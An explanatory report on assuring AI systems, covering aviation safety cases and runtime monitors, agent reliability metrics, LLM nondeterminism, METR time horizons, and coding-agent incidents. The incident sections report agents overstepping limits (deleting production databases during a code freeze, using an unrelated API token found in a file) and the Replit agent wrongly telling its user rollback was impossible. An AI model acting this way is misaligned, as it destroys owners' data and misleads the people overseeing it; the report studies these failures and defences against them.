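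Daedalean's chief executive told AOPA that the network always gives the same output for the same input, and the article concludes that it is "always predictable". But this only shows that the network is consistent. A camera in flight almost never records the same image twice, so a pilot needs to know how the network will treat images that differ from those in the tests. AOPA does report one useful prediction, that performance falls as visibility gets worse.

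### A small safety case

An applicant can bring all this evidence together in a safety case. The table shows a much simplified one for a hypothetical traffic detector.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In daylight with good visibility, the detector gives timely warning of at least 95% of approaching aircraft |
| Argument | It met the target in test encounters, the encounters represent the stated conditions, and the installed version behaves like the tested one |
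| Evidence | 2,000 test encounters with 40 late or missing warnings, and a comparison of the two versions' outputs |
| Doubt | All the tests took place in summer, and a white glider may be harder to see against snow |

The doubt is about the second part of the argument, that the encounters represent the stated conditions. The developer can test the detector over snow, exclude snow from the claim, or openly accept the gap as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a doubt a defeater and want every defeater in a finished case to be either refuted or accepted in this way.

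They also want reviewers to ask how much a piece of evidence adds. The summer tests would have gone equally well whether or not the detector works over snow, so even a million of them would not show whether it does. Reviewers would learn much more from a hundred encounters over snow. A detector that misses 2% of aircraft there has a 98% chance of missing no more than five of the hundred, compared with about 1 in 50,000 for a detector that misses 20%.

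### Bloomfield and Rushby on AI safety cases

Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and they find that people in AI often use them with too little scepticism. They require each claim to follow logically from the claims beneath it, and say that nobody should be able to think of new information that would change the conclusion.

AI has trouble meeting this standard because developers lack a theory that leads "from something measured to something useful". Engineers can cite an accepted theory of what tests reveal about conventional code, but no comparable theory lets them infer from 2,000 successful encounters how an AI system will handle the next one. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore think that random tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, give very low confidence. More such testing would not be enough, because critical systems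 need different methods from everyday ones.

Another problem with general-purpose models is that hazards depend on where people use a system, and the developer of a language model may not know whether it will end up in an office or a chemical plant. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest working through representative applications in detail, starting with what could go wrong in each. They criticise Guaranteed Safe AI, the proposal to prove that a system is safe within a model of the world, for covering only three of the eight steps they find in conventional safety engineering. It omits hazard analysis and the check that the requirements deal with the hazards, which are the steps where aircraft have failed in practice.

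They recommend relying less on the model, and compare trying to make a model safe by adjusting the model itself to "the fox guarding the henhouse". Instead, they suggest adding a guard, much like the monitor in runtime assurance, and further layers of protection in case the guard fails. A second system developed by a separate team can also help, but nobody can say by how much.

Much of this is persuasive, but the standard for a finished argument depends on which doubts reviewers can think of. Snow, for example, can't be listed as a doubt until someone thinks of it. People find it hard to anticipate how neural networks will fail, so a safety case can answer every listed doubt and still miss an important one.

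### The National Academies' findings

The US National Academies' 2025 study also calls for the rest of a system to cope with a network's errors, and it describes a conflict between two ways of working. Safety engineers traditionally move from requirements through design to testing, because mistakes cost less to fix when found early. Many software teams keep improving a product after release. Certification suits the first approach, but the committee expects some learned systems to need continual retraining, which is closer to the second. EASA's compromise is to retrain systems on the ground, which keeps each version stable but requires new evidence for every update. The National Academies add that neither approach properly captures how people cause and prevent harm.

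### Process evidence or confinement

The drafts leave open how far regulators can rely on evidence about development. Some in the industry think existing methods can be extended to neural networks. Ford, interviewed in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, sees no need to "reinvent assurance" and would judge each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, however engineers built it. This view has a strong precedent. Regulators accept flight software on evidence of careful development, with very good results, even though nobody has shown by measurement that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

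But that evidence worked for software that people could read, because reviewers could trace each requirement to the code and ask why a particular line was there. Training records can show that engineers chose the data carefully, but not what the network learned from it. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* states that safety assurance for such systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance.

Others would put conventional safeguards around the network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes such a safety net because tests alone cannot cover every input. Like runtime assurance in fighter aircraft, it works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it. For the cruise-altitude adviser, a few lines of code could reject any altitude above the aircraft's limit. PilotEye would be harder to check, because a program that could detect the gliders it missed would have to be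 a better detector.

PilotEye's safeguard is that it only supplements the pilot's own lookout and other equipment. If it misses an aircraft, the pilot is no worse off, provided they keep looking. But pilots may not keep looking. In medicine, clinicians who saw an AI's predictions, some of them wrong, made worse treatment decisions than they had made alone. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants people to keep sole authority over decisions and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses. Taken literally, that view would rule out most neural networks, including some that could warn pilots of aircraft they had not seen.

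EASA's early policy gives developers little reward for confining learned components. In conventional designs, an independent safeguard can allow engineers to assign a lower assurance level to the component it protects. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will not lower the level of a learned component merely because it is part of a larger system. The precaution is sensible while experience is limited, but developers would have more reason to build good safeguards if proven ones counted in their favour.

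For now, EASA plans to accept learning assurance only up to level C, where a failure should not kill anyone. That is a reasonable place to gain experience. At levels A and B, a simple, independent check would be much stronger evidence than training records, because it would work regardless of what the network had learned. The hardest case is an aircraft that has no pilot on board and depends on a camera to avoid other aircraft, because learning assurance is too weak there and nobody has a simple check to replace it.

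## Measuring how reliable AI agents are

The aviation drafts leave out most language models, but companies already use AI agents to change bookings, issue refunds and edit code. Before deploying an agent, a company usually looks at its accuracy, the share of tasks it completed in a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Most benchmarks run each task once, in an environment that never changes. The resulting figure doesn't show whether the agent would succeed at the same task on another day, or how much damage it does when it fails.

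Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured these properties separately for 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo was among the oldest, and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were among the newest. Over those two years the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable.

### Two benchmarks and twelve metrics

The first benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service at an airline. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes records, and must follow rules on matters such as refunds. The agent passes if the database ends up in the right state. The second, GAIA, has 165 questions that take several steps, such as finding a figure on the web and combining it with one from a spreadsheet. People find these questions simple and typically answer over 90% of them correctly.

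Each model attempted every task five times. Further runs changed one thing at a time:

- **Wording.** GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos and phrases such as "latest census pls".
- **Faults.** A program interfered with 20% of the agent's calls to its tools, for example by simulating a timeout or a server error.
- **Formats.** The tools returned the same information in another form, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", or under a different field name.

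After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. They also had GPT-4o read the records of the runs and look for broken rules. They used all this to calculate twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way |
| | Mix of actions | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action |
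| | Order of actions | Whether they use them in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady the cost of successful runs is |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with faulty tools, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
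| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Squared error of the stated confidence, which reflects both of the above |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations were when they occurred |

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. They exclude safety because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

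### Equal accuracy, unequal consistency

Suppose an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task. The variance of the outcome is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Outcome consistency divides the variance by this maximum, subtracts the result from 1 and averages over all tasks:

*C* = average of 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) = average of (2*p* − 1)²

An early preprint of the study stated this calculation incorrectly, and the version of June 2026 corrects it.

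Two agents can both be 60% accurate but differ in consistency. Agent A always solves the same 60 tasks in a hundred and always fails the other 40. Every *p* is 1 or 0, so its consistency is 1. Agent B solves every task 60% of the time, so its consistency is (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. A company can find out which tasks agent A fails and give them to people, but it can't do this with agent B, which fails every task 40% of the time.

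Agent B is still very useful when someone can recognise the right answer, because at least one of five attempts at a task succeeds 99% of the time. But if five customers make the same request, all five attempts succeed only 8% of the time.

Five runs is a small sample for measuring consistency. If the observed success rates were used directly in the formula, agent B would score about 0.23 on average, because a short series of runs often looks more uniform than the agent really is. A high score also doesn't mean that an agent performs well, since an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent.

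### Pricing severity

The safety metrics combine in the simple way that engineers define risk, as probability times severity:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. A safety score of 0.99 can therefore mean high-severity violations in 1% of tasks or low-severity violations in 4%. An airline might tolerate small errors in 4% of its refunds but could not let an agent expose customers' data in 1% of conversations.

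The weights make this worse because a severe violation counts only four times as much as a slight one, whereas the FAA's guidance for aircraft accepts minor failures a million times as often as catastrophic ones. Rabanser and colleagues do report compliance and severity separately, and a buyer should look at those two figures before the combined one.

### How the models scored

Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. One likely reason is that τ-bench limits the agent to a small, fixed set of actions, while GAIA uses the open web, where there are many more ways to go wrong.

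Outcome consistency was low in every model, including the newest. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes them harder to audit even when they succeed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

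Most models performed well despite faulty tools and changed formats, but the fault test seems to have been easy. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. The chance that all three retries fail is only 10.5%, so the agent would see a fault in about 2% of its calls.

Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy. On GAIA, several lost a lot, because an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and not recover. Customers phrase the same request in different ways, so this weakness is likely to show up in use.

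Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but every model remained overconfident on τ-bench, and Opus 4.7 was underconfident on GAIA. Part of the overconfidence on τ-bench had come from errors in the benchmark, because an agent that solves a task but is marked wrong looks overconfident. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26, on which calibration was noticeably better.

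A well-calibrated agent can still leave users unable to tell which results to trust. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination measures how well confidence scores do this, using the same statistic (AUC) that researchers used for Epic's sepsis model. On τ-bench, discrimination generally improved, but from a very low level, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had confidence scores that were even modestly useful for picking out failures. On GAIA, most models did somewhat better than chance, but the newer ones were no better than the older ones, and some were worse. An agent that cannot detect its own likely failures is also a poor judge of when to hand a task to a person.

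Compliance is the other clear success. Newer models broke far fewer rules, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The test has 26 tasks with five runs each, and these 130 runs are too few to estimate the rate of rare, severe violations reliably. Even if 130 independent runs produced no severe violations, the true rate could be as high as 2.3% by the rule of three. The uncertainty is greater here because five runs of the same task are not independent.

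### What the scores leave out

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. It covers two benchmarks, with one surrounding program for each, and a different program might change the results. The choice of metrics is partly a matter of judgement. The safety scores depend on how GPT-4o, a language model older than most of those it judged, interpreted the records. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

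The metrics also do not give a failure rate in the engineering sense. Such a rate requires an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and stated operating conditions, and general-purpose agents have none of these. For example, an agent that can visit any website has no meaningful operational design domain. The researchers present their scores as something to measure while the field works on the definitions.

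They recommend that a company set minimum scores an agent must meet before it leaves a trial, with stricter ones for agents that act without review. They also argue that people could have used their metrics to foresee well-known incidents, such as Replit's coding agent deleting a live database. This is plausible, but they matched the metrics to the incidents afterwards and did not test the agents involved.

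### Why identical prompts give different answers

Some of the variation between runs is deliberate. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt ought to produce the same answer every time, but it often doesn't.

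A popular but incomplete explanation for nondeterminism in language models is that rounding makes a sum depend slightly on the order of addition, as in the ACAS Xu networks, and that the many cores working at once in a graphics processor might finish in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that one large matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on such a processor, gave results identical to the last digit.

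They traced the variation to other people's requests:

1. A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together, as a batch.
2. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
3. In a large batch, each core can add up a whole row of numbers by itself. In a small batch some cores would stand idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the parts.
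4. The numbers are now added in a different order, and the rounding differs slightly.
5. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which of them comes first. Everything after that point continues from a different text.

The researchers asked Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, a thousand times at temperature zero to write about the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

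Both answers are correct, and a reader would hardly notice the difference. In an agent, the two tokens might begin different commands, and each command would return a different result for the model to work from. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of graphics processors also affect the output. In models that reason at length before answering, tiny differences near the start can grow into different lines of reasoning and change the accuracy.

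Making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size fixes this. With that change, all thousand texts about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the time for a thousand requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, then fell to 42 after some tuning. Thinking Machines expects further tuning to help. A 60% increase is a lot for a company that serves millions of customers, but an investigator who needs to reproduce a failure can easily accept it.

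The fix makes the model repeatable, but the agent may still vary because web pages change and tools time out. Repeatability also has limited value. Without randomness, agent B would solve some tasks every time and fail others every time, much like agent A, but the list of failures would hold only for the exact prompts tested. If a customer added a comma, that would be a new prompt with its own fixed but untested outcome.

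### Systematic and random errors

Random failures call for different remedies from systematic ones, so it helps to know which kind an agent has. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates them with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Error consists of bias, which recurs in every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. The paper calls variance's share of the error "error-incoherence".

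The formula applies to the two agents above if a success counts as 1, a failure as 0, and the error is the squared distance from 1. A task that an agent completes with probability *p* then has a squared bias of (1 − *p*)² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which add up to the failure rate, 1 − *p*. Agent A's error of 0.4 is all bias. Agent B's error is 0.16 bias and 0.24 variance, so its incoherence is 60%.

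A very capable AI system may consistently pursue the wrong goal if most of its error is systematic (bias), but its failures will look more like industrial accidents if most of its error is random (variance). One study found that the random share of the error grows as models reason for longer and take more actions, even when the tasks are equally difficult. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks but not on hard ones. In a fully controlled artificial setting, variance came to dominate as the models grew.

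A larger model can be more incoherent without being more erratic, because incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, and that share can rise while both bias and variance fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.02 and 0.08. Incoherence rises from 25% to 80%, yet the larger model has a quarter of the total error and varies slightly less. Total error and variance are more informative than incoherence for deciding whether to deploy the larger model.

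In some settings, random errors can be reduced by running the task several times and taking the majority answer. For agent B, the majority answer is right 68% of the time with five runs and about 98% with 101. Voting doesn't help agent A, because it fails the same tasks in every run. Voting also requires that the answers be compared before anyone acts on them, so it can't prevent errors when each run issues a refund itself.

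### Whether capability will take care of reliability

Many people expect the whole problem to shrink as models improve, and they are partly right, because an agent that almost never fails has little room to be inconsistent. For a given accuracy *a*, outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2*a* − 1)². At 60% accuracy that minimum is 0.04, as with agent B. It rises to 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%.

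The best evidence that agents are heading that way comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR (2026), this horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and growth has since become faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours.

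A 50% success rate is a low standard for critical work, and time horizons shrink quickly when the standard rises. In 2025, METR measured a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. If the same ratio held for a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50%, its 80% horizon would be about five hours. Under METR's usual curve, in which the odds of success fall steadily with the logarithm of task length, that model's 99% horizon would be roughly six minutes.

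A more hopeful reading of the same curve is that models are unreliable at tasks they have only just become able to do. If the curve keeps its shape and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a task that models complete half the time today will be one they complete 80% of the time in about nine months and 99% of the time in about two and a half years. Each further tenfold cut in failures would take about another 15 months.

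These figures are rough, especially those for high success rates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. An estimate in that range, like the six minutes above, therefore means very little. The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a plausible error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

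Long tasks are the hardest to measure. In January 2026, METR had actual human completion times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, also reports a gap between ability and reliability that doesn't depend on a fitted curve. Of 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once but only 4 reliably.

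Another argument for putting capability first is that some tasks need only a modest success rate. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, Gregory Lewis points out that for a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success at all would be transformative, and a higher success rate would be a bonus. An AI system that proves a famous theorem once in a hundred attempts is very useful if a computer can check the proofs and discard the 99 failures.

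Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would also be perfectly reliable, but they consider this irrelevant in practice because models are still far from perfect on realistic tasks and people keep moving on to harder ones. Until that changes, two equally accurate agents can differ in how predictable their failures are. The evidence only covers models through May 2026, so it cannot show whether the pattern holds for later ones.

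Both sides can be right about different work. Where a failed attempt is easy to detect and does no harm, capability matters most, because repeated attempts make up for inconsistency. METR finds the fastest progress in checkable work of this kind. The same models do worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the organisation expects of employees.

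Agents are not yet good at checking their own work either. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on how agents fail. One of the papers tested ten leading agents and found that more reasoning or more attempts did not reliably help, partly because the agents could not tell which of their attempts had succeeded. This is another example of the discrimination problem, and it limits how far an agent can turn occasional success into dependable success without outside help.

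Whether an agent is reliable enough for a mission-critical system depends on whether anything can stop a bad action before it takes effect. A programmer who reviews an agent's code can reject one suggestion in ten and still save time. An agent with the same error rate and direct access to a customer database would make a hundred mistakes in every thousand actions, some of which might be irreversible.

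## Coding agents that deleted live data

A coding agent writes software and runs commands for its user, often with the user's own access to servers and databases. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a customer's production database, the live one that a business relies on. In April 2026, a different agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company. Both agents had been given written instructions meant to prevent such damage. Both companies recovered their data only because the agents had not destroyed every copy.

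### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app by "vibe coding". He described what he wanted in plain language, and Replit's agent wrote the code. His company's account, published by SaaStr, and his posts, collected in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), give this sequence:

1. After nine days of work, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The test version and the live version of the app shared this one database, which Lemkin had not expected.
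2. Lemkin declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing without permission. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.
3. During the freeze, the agent ran some database queries that returned nothing. It then ran commands that deleted the data.
4. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the database because it had destroyed every version.
5. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and reported on 19 July that it had worked.
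6. On 20 July he tried to impose another freeze, and the agent broke that one too.

Replit's documentation described the rollback function, as The Stack noted, but according to SaaStr the agent had no access to it. SaaStr calls the agent's statement about the rollback a lie. A simpler explanation is that the model lacked the information and generated a plausible answer. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", and many reports repeated this as the cause, but it deserves little weight because the same model had just been wrong about the rollback.

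Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025). Within days of the incident, he announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, agent access to the documentation, and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. Developers now have to move changes into production themselves, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

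Separating the development database from the live one is the most important of these changes, because an agent cannot delete a database it cannot reach, whatever it infers from an empty query. The separation also slows work down. On Replit's forum, in *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user calls it "a little annoying", and another suggests connecting the live app to the development database, which would restore the arrangement that failed in 2025.

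SaaStr objects that a planning mode still does not enforce a freeze, because the user has to stay in it. Replit could enforce one by removing the agent's write access until the user lifts the freeze.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what happened on Friday, 24 April:

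1. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system.
2. It found that a credential did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway.
3. For this it needed an API token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
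4. It sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, which held the production database.
5. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane puts the time at nine seconds.
6. The volume's backups disappeared with it.

The next morning, customers came to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane confirmed that Railway later recovered the data, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

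Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that the token covered the whole account, the broadest access Railway offers. By Crane's account, the token was created to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know it could delete anything. These two first-hand accounts contradict TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, which describes the agent as "allowed to operate with production-level access" and so suggests that PocketOS had decided to grant that access.

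Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full authority. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment such as staging, but concedes that Railway's screens did not make the choice obvious. A narrower token might not have helped much because, as Abdelwahab describes them, these tokens limit where a program can act but not what it can do there. If the domains belonged to live services, a token for managing them would have needed access to production, so it might still have been able to delete the volume.

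The accounts of the backups are easier to reconcile. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps copies at another site for disaster recovery.

Railway already knew that its API deleted volumes immediately, without the 48-hour delay that applied in its dashboard. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume this way. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API, announcing the change in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the scope of each token clearer.

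### A test database that was live

In July 2026 a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website and let it repair the database's structure by itself. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's account. The agent used Prisma, a database tool, to compare the intended structure with the actual one. Prisma needs a "shadow" database for this, a disposable one in which it replays past changes, but the agent gave it the address of the live database.

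Prisma says its tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without requiring confirmation. The reset affected all 22 tables, and two disappeared because the old list of changes did not include them. The agent then stopped and reported what it had done. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content, according to the AI Incident Database.

Human error can be misreported as a deletion by an AI agent. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an agent had deleted the finished second series of *The Challenge Sverige*. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. TV4's investigation is the best available evidence, though it is not independent. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to start again and the premiere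 moved to 2027. A working backup would have saved the edit whether a person or an agent had deleted it.

### Conditions for a permanent loss

| Condition | Replit | PocketOS | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction served as the barrier | Code freeze, with repeated warnings | Rules against guessing and destructive commands | A warning in Prisma's documentation |
| The agent had too much access | Development and production shared a database | A token for domains could delete storage | Full access to the live database |
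| Nothing asked for confirmation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backups were within reach | No, rollback worked | Partly, but copies at another site survived | Partly, some data had to be rebuilt |

The first three conditions made the deletions possible, and the fourth determined how much the owners lost. Removing any one of the first three might have prevented the deletion, but the instruction is the least reliable one to start with. As part of the model's input, it makes a forbidden command less likely, but no part of the software checks the command against it. Even a small chance of disobeying adds up over many tasks. Newer models break fewer rules in tests, which lowers that chance, but the instruction still cannot block a command.

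Instructions can also fail to cover the action an agent takes. One of the rules that the PocketOS agent later quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code. Deleting a storage volume is far more destructive, but the rule did not cover it because it is not a git command.

Similar reports continue to appear, involving models from more than one developer. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's Antigravity describes how the agent, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, wiped a database while trying to reset a password. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* report losses on personal computers in the autumn of 2026. These reports show that the failure mode persists, but not how common it is, because nobody publishes the number of sessions that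 end without damage.

### Limits outside the model

Engineers can instead make the worst outcomes impossible, or at least reversible, whatever command the model produces. This limits the damage even when they can't predict what the agent will do. Crane reached the same conclusion, writing that enforcement has to be in the systems an agent calls, not in "a paragraph of text the model is supposed to read and obey".

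The oldest of these limits is least privilege, which means giving each credential only the access its task requires. A token can be limited by place, operation and time. The cloud company DigitalOcean, for example, treats deleting a database as a separate permission, described in *database:delete*, which the owner has to add to a token. If the token in the file that the PocketOS agent found had been limited this way, the agent could only have changed some web addresses. Tokens that expire within an hour would also help, since an agent is less likely to find a working one in an old file.

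Typed tool interfaces restrict the commands themselves. Instead of a command line where it can type anything, an agent gets a short list of functions with defined inputs. The list might include a function for adding a domain, which accepts a service and a web address, but no function for deleting storage. Types could also have prevented the July mistake. Prisma accepted any database address as the shadow database. If it had required a database that someone had created and labelled as disposable, it would have rejected the live one. Prisma has since gone further with a design that has no shadow database.

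Railway offers agents an interface with predefined tools and short-lived tokens. Abdelwahab writes that this makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue", but that claim is too strong. An agent can misuse a permitted tool, or bypass the interface if other routes are poorly controlled. The PocketOS agent did not use Railway's safer routes because it had found a token for the direct one.

A dry run shows what a command would do without making the changes. A message such as "This will delete 22 tables" is much easier to judge than a line of code. But the preview itself has to be harmless. In the July case, the agent ran a comparison, the sort of command that people use as a preview, and the comparison wiped the database.

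Delayed deletion helps even when everyone has misunderstood the command. The system hides the data at first and destroys it only after a set period. Someone must notice the loss in time, and the agent must not be able to skip the wait. In an engineering post on Railway's mechanism, Abdelwahab describes a function that deletes data immediately if the request lacks certain information, such as the user's identity. Refusing the request would be safer.

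Backups protect against anything the delay misses, provided the agent's credentials don't let it delete them. They also have to be recent, since Crane's three-month-old copy was of limited use to a firm with customers waiting at the counter. Someone also has to test them by restoring one, because a failed backup can go unnoticed until it is needed.

A budget limits how much an agent can do in a given time. If Replit's agent had been allowed to delete at most 50 records an hour, and someone had checked the log every four hours, it could have deleted no more than 200 of the 1,206 executive records before anyone noticed. A budget can also limit spending, and Lemkin had run up $607.70 in extra charges after three and a half days of work.

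### A rule in AgentSpec

Some limits depend on the situation, so a fixed permission is too blunt. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such rules. A program checks them each time the agent is about to act, much as the monitor in the Simplex design checks a controller. Their introductory example concerns an agent that can send money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
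trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

A user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob. The rule then works as follows:

1. **Trigger.** The model proposes a transfer. The surrounding program recognises this type of action and pauses before carrying it out.
2. **Condition.** A short piece of ordinary code looks up the recipient. The exclamation mark means "not", so the condition is true if this Bob is not a family member. If a rule has several conditions, all must be true.
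3. **Enforcement.** If the condition is true, the program asks the user. If the user refuses, the agent stops. If Bob is the user's son, the transfer goes ahead without a question.

A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a prepared action instead, or have the model reconsider. The last option is the weakest because it returns the decision to the system that made the mistake.

A similar rule for PocketOS could check every command that deletes storage and stop the agent unless the volume is on a list of disposable ones. Because the PocketOS agent sent its request from a general command line, the rule would have to either recognise a deletion inside a line of text or run at Railway, where every deletion arrives in the same form.

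Wang and colleagues tested rules of this kind in three settings. In the first, they gave a coding agent 750 risky tasks, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent refused many of them and tried to run code for 422. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. Most of the unflagged programs came from two categories in which the agent had written harmless code instead of what the task asked for. Excluding those two categories, the rules flagged 91%, consistent with the paper's headline figure of over 90%.

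In the second setting, a household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories. Without them, the robot completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With the rules, its success rate on safe tasks fell slightly, from 59% to 54%. In the third setting, driving, the rules prevented law-breaking in all eight scenarios. Checking a coding agent's action took about 3 milliseconds, while the agent's whole run averaged 25 seconds, so the delay is not a reason to go without such rules.

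These results show that the method works for risks that have already been described, since the researchers wrote the coding rules from descriptions of the risks in the test. They provide no evidence about deletion by coding agents. The agent refused all 30 tasks in the category for deleting sensitive files, so the rule for that category was never needed.

The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules, after showing it some examples. Its rules stopped 87% of the risky code but prevented law-breaking in only five of the eight driving scenarios. Some rules were too narrow and protected the configuration files named in the examples but not similar ones. Others were too broad. For example, o1 was told to prevent dangerous spills and banned the robot from pouring anything, so it could not water a plant.

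### Harms without a rule

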